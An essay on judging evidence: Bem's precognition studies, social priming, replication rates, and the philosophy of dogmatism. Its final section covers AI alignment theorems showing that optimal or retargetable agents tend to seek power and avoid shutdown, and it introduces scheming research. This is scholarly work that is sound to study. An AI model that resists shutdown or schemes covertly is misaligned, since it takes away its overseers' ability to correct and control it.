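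Better controls and further studies with different weaknesses raise the limit. Two studies that each have an independent 10% chance of such a flaw can together give a ratio of up to 100. But if all nine of Bem's experiments shared one flaw, such as a habit of looking for whichever comparison worked, the limit for the whole set is still 10.

The limit applies to failed replications too. If a careless team has a 20% chance of missing a real effect, its failure to find one can lower the odds that the effect exists by at most a factor of 5. Sceptics who assign a high chance of error to Bem must also allow for error by the people who tried to repeat his work.

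### The replications and the Transparent Psi Project

The entry *Feeling the future* in FORRT's online record of replications lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work. Seven failed and one had mixed results. In one paper, Ritchie and colleagues reported three failed attempts at the word-practice experiment. Believers could still cite a later review that found a positive effect in 11 of 14 studies like Bem's first one. When a preregistered replication found no effect, Bem objected to its choice of pictures.

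People who disagree about a result can design and run a study together, an approach called adversarial collaboration, which Wagenmakers and colleagues had recommended. The Transparent Psi Project followed much of their advice. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a panel of 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not accept it agreed on a design for repeating his first experiment. Bem was on the panel. The software sent the data straight to a public repository, experimenters had to submit a video showing that they could follow the script, and outside auditors checked the software and data. The panel also approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome before anyone collected data.

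The 2,115 participants, tested at ten laboratories, guessed right in 49.89% of 37,836 erotic trials. Kekecs and colleagues calculate that this result is 72 times as likely if people guess at random as if they do better than chance. They conclude that Bem's original finding was probably an artefact, though they can't rule out an extremely small effect or some other form of psi. This is much stronger evidence than another failed replication by sceptics would have been, because Bem's side had already approved the pictures and the procedure.

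Even strict methods can produce odd results. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three more studies with 26,483 participants in total. The first found no precognition, but people guessed right slightly less often than chance (49.48%). The second tested this reversed effect in 127,000 new trials and confirmed it (49.65%, p = 0.013). The third, with 217,800 trials, found no effect (50.07%). The team thinks a false positive is the most likely explanation. A reader who accepted every preregistered confirmation would have believed, until the third study, that people have a slight ability to avoid erotic pictures they have not yet been shown.

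### What the paper revealed about psychology

Readers were right not to start believing in precognition, but those who gave the paper no more thought missed its lesson. Bem had obtained his results with ordinary methods, so if precognition didn't exist, those methods could make almost anything look real. This table compares three explanations, using invented numbers.

| Explanation | Probability before the paper | Chance of such a paper if this is right | Probability after the paper |
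|---|---|---|---|
| Precognition exists | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in 108,000 |
| It doesn't, and psychology's methods are lax | 20% | 50% | 93% |
| It doesn't, and psychology's methods are strict | 80% | 1% | 7% |

Precognition becomes slightly more plausible, but nearly all of the change should be in what the reader thinks of psychologists' methods. A reader who doesn't believe a striking conclusion still has to explain how someone got the evidence for it, and that explanation may affect many of the reader's other beliefs.

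Wagenmakers and colleagues drew this lesson at once. They wrote that Bem had followed the field's implicit rules and presented more studies than journals usually required, so the rules had to change. Many psychologists came to agree. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists Bem's paper among the events that set off the field's reforms in the 2010s, along with the exposure of Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who had made up data.

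### Kahneman and social priming

Priming means exposing people to a word, picture or idea that influences what they do next. Some kinds are uncontroversial. Reading the word "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse" a moment later. Social priming researchers claimed much more dramatic effects. John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published the most famous study in 1996. Students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", then walked down a corridor more slowly than students who had seen neutral words.

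Kahneman described this and similar studies in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He knew that audiences often found them hard to believe, but he told readers that "disbelief is not an option". He wrote that the results were neither made up nor flukes, so readers had to accept the main conclusions.

Other researchers soon had trouble repeating the studies. In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found that the words about old age didn't affect how fast they walked. In a second experiment, people did walk more slowly, but only when their experimenters expected them to. In 2014, the Many Labs project retested 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 people. Only two clearly failed to replicate, and both were social priming effects. In 2018, researchers at 23 laboratories tested a claim that thinking about professors makes people better at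 trivia questions. With almost 4,500 participants, they found a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point.

Kahneman noticed the problem earlier than most. In September 2012, he emailed priming researchers to warn them that he saw a train wreck coming and urged them to check one another's results. In 2017, after a blog post criticised the statistics behind his chapter on priming, he replied that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He still thought some priming of behaviour was real, but he no longer believed the effects were as large or reliable as he had said.

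Kahneman was well placed to see this in 2011, since his first paper with Amos Tversky was about researchers who trust small samples too much. The old-age experiments had 30 participants each. A study with 15 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even if an effect is real and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance that ten studies all succeed is less than one in a thousand. A long run of small studies that all worked was therefore a sign that failures had gone unpublished or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a positive result.

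Kahneman argued that so many published studies couldn't all be flukes. That would have been a good argument if the studies' possible flaws had been independent, but the same journals had filtered nearly all of them and the researchers had learned the same habits, so the limit of 1/f applied to the literature as a whole. He later defended the principle that people should accept well-supported conclusions even when they seem implausible, citing climate change, but said that it holds only if researchers publish all the relevant results, which seems right. Bem's paper was also a warning about priming in particular, because it came from the same field and relied on much the same methods.

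### How often findings replicate

Readers can now judge a field's reliability by how often its results replicate. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 studies from leading psychology journals. *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?* puts the success rate at about a third, while The New York Times (2026) gives 39%. Both figures are fair, because 36% of the replications reached statistical significance and the teams judged 39% successful. Only about 25% of the social psychology replications reached significance, compared with about 50% in cognitive psychology.

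The largest recent project is SCORE, a collaboration of 865 researchers funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% succeeded, both overall and in psychology, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so even a reader who expects a finding to replicate should usually expect a smaller effect.

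These rates depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás argue in *Evaluation of replication success* (2026) that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle the matter. When they combined the two, they found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the method. So it would be wrong to conclude that half of social science is false. A finding can also replicate and still be misinterpreted if both studies use the same faulty measure.

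A field's replication rate can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a published result supports its hypothesis. Suppose that 20% of the hypotheses psychologists test are true (an invented figure) and that about half of the published positive findings are true. A typical published finding then raises the odds that its hypothesis is true from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. A positive result from a single honest test with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold would have a likelihood ratio of 16.

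Newer papers may do better, because many journals now require data sharing or encourage preregistration, but nobody knows how much better. One paper reported very high replication rates for new findings, which would have been encouraging, but it was retracted (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*).

### How well people forecast replications

Several projects have asked people to predict which findings will replicate. Some use prediction markets, where participants trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price serves as a forecast. Twardy (2021) summarises a study by Gordon and colleagues that pooled four such projects, covering 103 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time, and surveys of the same researchers were slightly less accurate.

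SCORE tried markets and structured group discussions. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The markets were typically right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. (The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% and 78%, which are the best scores rather than the typical ones.)

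Laypeople also do better than chance at predicting which findings will replicate. In 2020, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to judge 27 prominent findings from short descriptions. The participants were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

Machine predictions of replication have a mixed record. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that SCORE's three automated systems couldn't predict which claims would replicate. In a later public contest, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second.

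The last column of this table converts accuracy into a likelihood ratio, assuming forecasters are equally accurate about findings that replicate and findings that don't.

| Forecasters | Accuracy | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets (pooled projects and SCORE) | 73% | 2.7 |
| SCORE's discussion groups | 68% | 2.1 |
| Laypeople told how strong the evidence was | 67% | 2.0 |
| Automated systems, second round of the contest | 63% | 1.7 |
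| Laypeople given only a description | 59% | 1.4 |

None of these ratios is large. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied classic findings in social psychology and decision-making in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Market participants expected 70% to replicate, and 57% did. The team concludes that running a replication is far more informative than forecasting its result.

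### When a feeling of implausibility is informative

Psychologists' doubts about a finding are evidence that it won't replicate, and we can estimate how strong that evidence is. Kekecs and colleagues describe a project in which researchers gave forecasts for 21 social science experiments, 13 of which later replicated. On average, 43% of the psychologists thought a given finding had at least an even chance of failing. The figure was 26% for the 13 that replicated, so it must have been about 71% for the eight that failed. Doubt was thus about 2.7 times as common for findings that failed. If you start from SCORE's 49% for psychology, the chance that a finding will replicate falls to about 26% if a typical psychologist doubts it and rises to about 71% if they don't.

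A ratio of 2.7 can't justify the near-certainty with which people dismissed precognition. Their certainty came from the casinos and everything else that would have to be different if people could sense the future. A feeling of implausibility deserves most weight when you can turn it into an argument like this. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues have made a similar point about priming. If a few words could noticeably change how people behave, so should the thousands of other words and images they encounter every day, and these influences would interfere with one another so much that no single one could have a large and consistent effect.

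The feeling deserves much less weight when it comes from unfamiliarity. Everyone has spent a lifetime watching people, which may be why laypeople have some success with psychology. They have no experience of subatomic particles, and many well-established results in physics sound absurd to them. Impressions of whole fields can also mislead. In *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, forecasters expected 58% of economics findings and 42% of psychology findings to replicate. SCORE's replication rates were 42.5% for economics and 49% for psychology, though it completed replications of only 24 economics papers.

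Implausibility should also count only once. If you have already given a claim a low prior because it sounds unlikely, you can't lower your confidence in the paper again for the same reason. If that impression is your only reason for doubt, a well-powered replication by people with no stake in the original result should normally outweigh it.

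## Decide what to believe when you cannot find the flaw

Most people who rejected Bem's evidence for precognition in 2011 couldn't have said what was wrong with his experiments. They were right to reject it, but someone who always rejects evidence against their beliefs, even when they can't find a flaw in it, will never correct their mistakes. Philosophers who ask when it is reasonable to reject such evidence usually start from a puzzle that seems to justify rejecting far too much.

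### The dogmatism puzzle

Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that he didn't is then misleading, because it points to something false, and you can work this out before you see any. Nobody wants to be misled, so it seems you should ignore such evidence or, better still, avoid coming across it. The same would apply to anything else you know. Saul Kripke discovered this puzzle, and Gilbert Harman introduced it to other philosophers in 1973.

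Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge. You may know that Tom stole the book, but if a witness says Tom was abroad at the time, you may stop knowing it. You then also stop knowing that the witness is misleading you, so you have no excuse for ignoring the testimony.

Harman's explanation shows why you shouldn't ignore evidence once you have it. But as Salow (2024) explains in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Kripke and John Hawthorne both pointed out that it doesn't rule out taking precautions beforehand. Before the witness speaks, you still know that Tom is guilty, and Harman hasn't said why you shouldn't take a pill that would stop you from changing your mind, or avoid everyone who disagrees with you.

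Fallibilists, who think that almost everything we know has some chance of being false, reply that you should look at the evidence even though it is probably misleading, because it could help you so much if it isn't. Good's theorem about free information supports them. Salow thinks this reply has consequences that are too hard to accept. Either you should look at evidence that you know is misleading, in which case knowledge hardly matters for deciding what to do, or you lose your knowledge as soon as you face the decision, so that you know Tom is guilty only until someone offers you a witness.

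### Salow's newspapers and suitcase

Salow tries to solve the puzzle without relying on small chances of error. Suppose you read in the Times that Arsenal beat Chelsea last night. A dogmatist would avoid reading the Guardian, because you would have to give up this belief if the Guardian reported a different result. But this makes sense only if you think the Guardian might do so, and normally you don't, because it's a decent paper and will report an Arsenal win if there was one. Some other papers may be careless enough to get the result wrong, but you would still trust the Times over them.

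The general principle, which Salow calls Preservation, is that you never have to give up a belief when you learn something compatible with everything you already believed. If Preservation is true, you have no reason to avoid opposing evidence, because you should expect to find nothing strong enough to change your mind. Salow's dogmatist behaves badly because of too little confidence in those beliefs.

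Preservation may be false, though. Suppose you pick up your suitcase and judge that it weighs about 15 kg. Your estimate is imprecise, so you believe only that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. As far as you know, it might weigh more than 17.5 kg. But learning that it did would show that your estimate was far off, so you could no longer be sure it weighed less than 18 kg.

A dogmatist could now argue that you shouldn't check whether the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. If it doesn't, you will still believe it weighs less than 18 kg. If it does, you will give up that belief, which you now take to be true. So checking can't make your beliefs more accurate and might make them less so.

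Salow blames the rule behind this argument, which tells you to choose an option if you believe it will be at least as good as the alternative and might be better. He replaces it with a similar rule, which tells you to choose an option when you believe it will be better if their outcomes differ. Checking makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg. If you suppose it does, you are no longer sure it weighs less than 18 kg, so you can't say that keeping the belief would be better, and the new rule gives you no reason to avoid the scales.

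He concludes that you should stay open to evidence because, if the evidence you would find is strongly against your view, there is a good chance that you're wrong. This seems right, and it also applies to the pill, which would make a difference only if you came across strong evidence of Tom's innocence. In that case, you would want to be able to change your mind.

Salow assumes that you will respond rationally to the evidence you find, and says that avoiding evidence needn't be dogmatic if you won't. The solution therefore doesn't tell someone like Nina, who finds false claims convincing almost as often as true ones, to read every paper that contradicts her. Salow also makes an exception for selected evidence. If you believe that Arsenal won a match and someone searches for a newspaper that disagrees and shows it to you, you can reasonably keep your belief, because there are so many newspapers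 that such a search will usually turn up a false report.

### Fantl's defence of staying unmoved

If you study an argument and can't answer it, you still have to decide what to believe. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl calls an argument apparently flawless if you have spent a good while on it, find each step compelling, and have at most a vague idea of what might be wrong. He argues that even then you can sometimes go on knowing that the conclusion is false.

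Even if you can't find the flaw in Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, or in a trick proof that 1 = 0, you still know that the conclusion is false. Those are easy cases, but Fantl thinks the same holds for some controversial claims, such as that vaccines don't cause autism or that human activity is warming the planet. You can still know these are true when you can't find the flaw in an argument against them.

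Fantl's argument begins with his Principle of Modesty. If you know a controversial claim but aren't a specialist, there could easily be an argument against it in which you would find no flaw. Clever people are motivated to invent such arguments, and many of them use methods you can't assess. You should already know this, so you don't learn much when you meet one of these arguments. Fantl compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam sees in a magic mirror that his home is in danger and wants to go back, but Galadriel reminds him that he knew this might well be happening when he decided to stay away.

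The principle is based on humility about your ability to find flaws, which people tend to forget when they praise intellectual humility. But it justifies keeping a belief only if you allowed for the opposing arguments when you formed it. Someone who became certain of a claim after reading only one side should become less certain when they learn that the other side has a case.

Fantl also has to explain why you can set aside the argument's content, as well as the fact that it fooled you. He relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your reasoning is rather than about the subject itself. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, you solve a simple logic puzzle and then learn that someone has given you a drug that makes 80% of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. You are immune, but you don't know that, so you should be only about 20% confident in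 your answer. The facts of the puzzle still prove that you are right, but you can't trust yourself to see what they prove. Fantl thinks a layperson reading a statistical argument is in much the same position, even without the drug.

### Why the same failure should worry an expert more

Fantl concludes that an amateur who finds no flaw in an argument can often keep a belief that an expert would have to give up. An example with invented numbers shows why. An amateur and an expert both believe a claim and study an argument against it. Neither ever sees a flaw in a sound argument. The amateur misses the flaw in 60% of bad arguments, and the expert in only 5%. For simplicity, assume that the argument is sound if the claim is false, and flawed if the claim is true.

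The likelihood ratio in favour of the argument is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, when the amateur finds no flaw, and 1/0.05, or 20, when the expert finds none.

| Confidence in the claim before reading | After an amateur finds no flaw | After an expert finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 83% |
| 90% | 84% | 31% |
| 70% | 58% | 10% |

If knowledge required 95% confidence, the amateur who started at 99% could still know the claim after failing to find the flaw, but the expert who started at 99% could not. This is less unfair to experts because bad arguments seldom stump them. Of 100 bad arguments, 60 will stump the amateur and five will stump the expert.

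The amateur's confidence still falls a little in every row. It would stay the same only if sound and bad arguments looked flawless equally often. Fantl notes that people imagine flaws in arguments they dislike. An amateur who imagined flaws in 40% of sound arguments would find the other 60% flawless, the same share as for bad arguments, and so would learn nothing from finding no flaw.

Even an expert who can't find the flaw in an argument can reasonably keep a belief that is secure enough. A mathematician who can't find the mistake in a new proof that 1 = 0 shouldn't start to doubt arithmetic. Fantl admits that his principle about amateurs doesn't explain this, but the table's arithmetic does. If the proof had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that chance only to one in 50 million.

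Being an amateur doesn't always protect you, either. In another of Fantl's examples, a surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. Your employer sends you to the company doctor, and on the doctor's desk you see your X-ray with the note "No visible fracture". You can't read X-rays, and you see no fracture. You should now doubt the surgeon, because you wouldn't expect such an X-ray if the bone were broken. But if you had been sure that the company doctor would find something to show you whether or not it was broken, the X-ray should hardly change your mind. In a controversy, you should expect both sides to have arguments that look good, so the mere existence of another one is weak evidence.

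### From knowing to refusing to be moved

Fantl goes on to argue that you shouldn't even be open-minded toward an argument you know is misleading. By open-mindedness he chiefly means being willing to lose confidence if you study the argument, find each step compelling and find no flaw. He relies on the principle that you should act on what you know. If you know a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. Likewise, if you know an argument has a false conclusion, you shouldn't be willing to let it lower your confidence. In a later summary, *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl (2024) explicitly accepts the dogmatic conclusion that most philosophers have tried to escape.

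The obvious reply is that you might be wrong. Fantl thinks a person who gives this as a reason to stay open is taking back the claim to know. Otherwise they would have to tell themselves, "It's misleading and I'd better check whether it's misleading". That sounds absurd only because the speaker has already declared the matter settled. It makes sense to say, "It's probably misleading, and I'd better check".

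Fantl agrees with Harman that some arguments would destroy your knowledge if you encountered them, and that you should then change your mind. But he thinks you should be unwilling to change it until then. On this view, an expert who is 99% sure of a claim should, before reading the next argument, be unwilling to lower their confidence even if they find no flaw in it. If they then read it and find none, they should drop to 83%. Their earlier resolution is of little use, because they ought to abandon it in the situation it was made for. It is more helpful to ask, as Salow does, what the expert should believe on the supposition that they study the argument and find no flaw. The expert can answer "83%" in advance and stick to it.

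People could also misuse the rule by applying it to things they only think they know. Fantl replies that this is true of any rule with an "if" in it. If a gun is empty, it's safe to pull the trigger, and that remains true even though some people wrongly believe their guns are empty. He adds that the book isn't a complete guide, because it doesn't tell you when you know something. The reply is correct, but a true rule can still be a bad one to follow if you often misjudge when it applies, which is why gun owners learn to treat every gun as loaded.

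### Objections from the critics

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that amateurs can often keep their knowledge but thinks Fantl gives the wrong reason. For example, the philosopher Graham Priest has argued that some contradictions are true. You may find no flaw in his argument and still know that he is wrong, but the reviewer thinks this is because you can assume that most expert logicians aren't convinced. If you didn't know what they thought and relied only on how obviously false contradictions seem, your knowledge would be in doubt.

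Fantl's own treatment of statistics supports the reviewer. He thinks laypeople can dismiss meta-analyses that favour psychic powers but should accept the ones that link smoking to cancer, because trustworthy experts agree about smoking. Laypeople can't assess either kind themselves. He grants that they might have to give up their disbelief in psychic powers if such experts all endorsed those studies. In practice, then, whether laypeople can dismiss a study depends largely on expert opinion.

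The reviewer also argues that if you, as an amateur, could easily be fooled by a weak argument against your view of climate change, you could just as easily be fooled by a weak argument for it. Fantl answers that you may be a good judge of one kind of evidence and a poor judge of another. You can't assess a climate model, for example, but you have had a lifetime's practice in deciding whom to trust. This is a good answer when your belief rests on what the experts agree on, but a poor one when it rests on whatever evidence you happen to understand, because, as the reviewer says, that evidence may not be representative.

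The objection that the reviewer finds most vivid involves a novice and an expert who both know a claim and both fail to find the flaw in an argument against it. The expert loses the knowledge, while the novice apparently keeps it, even after watching the expert change their mind. Fantl has since said that an amateur who learns of an expert's failure may lose the knowledge too. The table suggests that if you trust the expert to miss only 5% of flaws, your confidence should fall from 90% to 31%, just as the expert's does. Your lack of skill is therefore a reason to stay confident only until you hear how the experts reacted.

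The reviewer's last complaint is that the view amounts to "ostrich epistemology", in which you get knowledge and then hide. Suppose you hear that many historians are about to say on television that George Washington was not the first American president. Fantl agrees that their testimony would destroy your knowledge, so on his principles you should apparently change the channel before they speak. Salow has a good answer. If you expect to hear something that would rightly change your mind, that expectation should already have changed it. The announcement is itself strong evidence about what historians think, and you still have that evidence after you change the channel.

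Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, doubts that amateurs can trust their sense of what is obvious, because that sense is reliable only in people who have seen enough of the relevant facts, and amateurs haven't. Fantl replies that you needn't be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong. He adds that laypeople have strong grounds for many claims outside their expertise, such as that the earth goes round the sun. But most people believe that because they trust astronomers, so the example supports the doubt more than it supports Fantl's reply.

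Ballantyne also suggests that amateurs should ask what an expert would do in their place. An expert who found no flaw would lose confidence, so perhaps the amateur should too. Fantl answers that an amateur who still knows the claim is true can presume that an expert would find the flaw. He is right that you shouldn't respond as an expert would, because your failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than an expert's. But his presumption is a prediction about experts, and you can often test it by asking one.

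In earlier work, Ballantyne raised a problem that applies to almost everyone with an opinion in a contested field. Suppose you studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago and reached a view. A quick search now turns up hundreds of relevant papers you haven't read, and some of them clearly challenge your view. Ballantyne holds that in many such cases it's no longer rational to keep your belief. Fantl is more optimistic than Ballantyne about how often knowledge survives, but his examples are claims with overwhelming evidence, such as that the Holocaust happened, and few views in economics or nutrition have that kind of support.

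### If you have only an opinion

Fantl lets people refuse an argument if they know that its conclusion is false. In a contested field, few people know this, though many believe they do. If two camps of equal size contradict each other and everyone claims to know, at least half of them are wrong. Fantl considers a person whose belief is very well supported but happens to be false. By refusing to be open-minded, this person gives up the only means of discovering the mistake. Fantl calls this consequence unfortunate but right. It is hard to accept as a policy for a whole field, because it would leave one camp permanently in error.

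The dogmatism puzzle doesn't arise for an ordinary opinion. If you are 70% confident that a diet is harmless, you can't deduce that the next study against it is misleading, only that its conclusion is probably false. So you have no general reason to avoid opposing arguments or to decide in advance that none of them will change your mind, though you may still be too busy to read them or too easily convinced to benefit from them.

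Fantl's best point still holds. Your failure to find a flaw is weak evidence if you would probably have missed it. If you miss 60% of flaws, failing to find one should lower your confidence in your view from 70% to 58%, which is far from changing your mind. If you miss 90% of them, your confidence should fall only to about 68%, a change you can reasonably ignore.

The same discount applies to arguments on your own side, so two opposing arguments that you can't fault should roughly cancel out, as rival analyses of red meat do. If you accept one as a proof and dismiss the other as a trick, your lack of expertise doesn't explain why you treat them differently.

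Experts can still help, but less than they do with smoking or vaccines, because in a contested field they disagree. You can ask a specialist who shares your opinion to look for the flaw, since they are motivated to find it. If they can't, you should change your mind much more than if only you had looked. Specialists in such fields probably miss more than 5% of flaws. If yours misses 30%, your confidence that the argument is flawed should fall from 70% to about 41% when they find nothing.

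Having only an opinion makes it easier to talk honestly with people who disagree. Fantl thinks you often shouldn't argue with people you know are wrong, because admitting that nothing they say will move you will probably alienate them, and hiding it deceives them. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees that you rarely owe an open mind to claims you know are false, but is more hopeful about conversation. If a friend who has lost their job starts to believe the QAnon conspiracy theory, you can ask how they came to believe it without pretending that they might persuade you. Fantl grants that this can work, but thinks it takes unusual charm, because the friend will want you to answer the theory point by point.

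A researcher who is 70% confident in a view doesn't face this problem. They can tell a paper's author that they found no flaw, that the paper lowered their confidence to 58%, and that they would lower it further if a specialist on their own side couldn't find a flaw either.

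## Check whether a formal result bears on the real question in AI alignment

A proof can pass specialists' checks and still have little to do with the question you care about. It is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and relevant if those premises are close enough to true of the things you want to understand. Checking validity usually takes specialist skill, but an outsider can often make progress on relevance by asking what each term in the theorem stands for.

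Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems by reinforcing whatever scores well, rather than writing goals into them, and different goals can lead to the same scores. Many of the field's theorems are about idealised agents, so a reader has to work out how much they imply about trained systems.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

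The best-known of these theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function assigns a reward to each outcome, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, which they define roughly as the ability to achieve many different goals.

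For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single end state, A, and the second leads to a hallway from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent stays forever in the end state it picks, and only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A is therefore best for 1/4 of reward functions, and for the other 3/4 the optimal policy takes the second door.

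The distribution hardly matters, as long as ties are negligible. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in six of them and to an end state behind the second door in the other 18. The general theorems use the same kind of counting, by swapping rewards among outcomes. If A is being shut down and the other end states are things the agent could do while still running, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. With 99 end states behind the second door, 99% of them would.

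Nobody gave this agent a wish to survive, so the example answers people who say that AI systems won't seek power because they didn't evolve as humans did. As *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out, the argument is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so systems with problematic objectives will have an incentive to seek it. The argument doesn't rely on the fact that humans seek power.

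### From optimal policies to trained systems

The proof is sound, but you need at least two more assumptions before you can apply it to real AI systems. Trained systems must behave enough like optimal policies, and the goals that training produces must be roughly typical of all possible reward functions.

Trained systems are often far from optimal. An agent that has never explored the hallway may not know what is there, and may repeat whatever earned it a reward before. Turner and colleagues left learned policies to later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that a similar result holds for agents even if they aren't close to optimal, if their decision-making is retargetable, meaning that you could point it at different outcomes by changing some setting.

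Suppose that for every setting that sends the agent to A, swapping A's role with that of B, C or D gives three other settings that send it through the second door. Then about three times as many settings lead through the second door as lead to A. Turner and Tadepalli apply this reasoning to a wide range of agents, including some that learn by interacting with their environment, and illustrate it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the left-hand door whatever its settings.

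This deals with much of the first assumption but not the second. Developers don't pick settings at random. Suppose they train the agent to value being shut down, so that you now draw A's reward from between 0 and 2 and the others still from between 0 and 1. Half the time, A's reward is above 1 and beats all the others. The other half of the time, A is best one time in four. A is then optimal for 62.5% of reward functions, and the share favouring the second door falls from 75% to 37.5%.

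The share also depends on how you divide the world into outcomes. If B, C and D are so alike that they always have the same reward, the agent has only two distinct outcomes to choose from, and the share falls to 50%. Describing the same situation in more detail can therefore make the second door look better.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem. They define a training-compatible goal set, the set of all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so. Training may have ruled out many goals, but the remaining ones can still differ in the value they assign to outcomes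 that never came up in training.

This makes the result more relevant, because it concerns goals that survive training rather than all goals. But it now matters which of the surviving goals the agent learns. If training tends to produce simple goals, or if developers include thousands of shutdown requests in training, the likely goals may differ considerably from a typical surviving goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers a similar objection, that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard for developers who actively try, as evolution did not. Its author still expects incentives to seek power to arise by default in systems that plan strategically and have problematic objectives.

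The full argument for worrying about power-seeking needs several further steps. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends three claims: that many goals give a system an incentive to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems could gain control of key levers of power. The 2021 theorems support only the first claim.

### What the critics accept

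Philosophers who criticise the theorems mostly accept the mathematics. David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* raises five challenges to the leading theorems. He has also stressed that a system could seek somewhat more power, but far less than it would need to disempower humanity. In the example, an agent that chooses the second door keeps three options open without taking anything from anyone.

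In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that they would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and give them more choices later. He finds no general bias toward the other things that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected nearly all intelligent agents to want, such as more resources. Gallow concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fears about superintelligence weakly at best.

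*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but accepts that this may not let us predict much about what future systems will do. According to the paper, the idea is a better guide to their behavior if we expect them to have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems right, because a little extra power may not be worth the trouble of getting, while complete control would help with almost any goal that depends on the outside world.

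Turner now has doubts too, mainly because readers treat the 2021 paper's result about optimal policies as evidence about trained ones. He has written on LessWrong that he fantasises about retracting that paper, though he still stands by the one on retargetable agents. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may end up wanting to please its owner.

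So the critics and the theorems' author agree about what the theorems prove. They disagree about the extra assumptions, and a non-specialist's time is also best spent on those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give the proof a 95% chance of being valid and the extra assumptions a 30% chance of holding for some future system. If both are true, you give the system a 75% chance of resisting shutdown. Otherwise, you give it a 10% chance.

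| What you find out | Chance that the system resists shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 28.5% |
| The proof is valid | 29.5% |
| The extra assumptions hold | 72% |
| The extra assumptions fail | 10% |

Checking the proof for weeks would shift your view of AI by one percentage point. A computer-checked version would give you the same assurance in a moment, and your view would still barely change.

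### Scheming research and the language of apes

Experiments on trained systems avoid some of these problems because they don't require assuming that the systems resemble optimal policies. But their results can still be hard to interpret. Many researchers look for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, so the comparison comes from inside the field.

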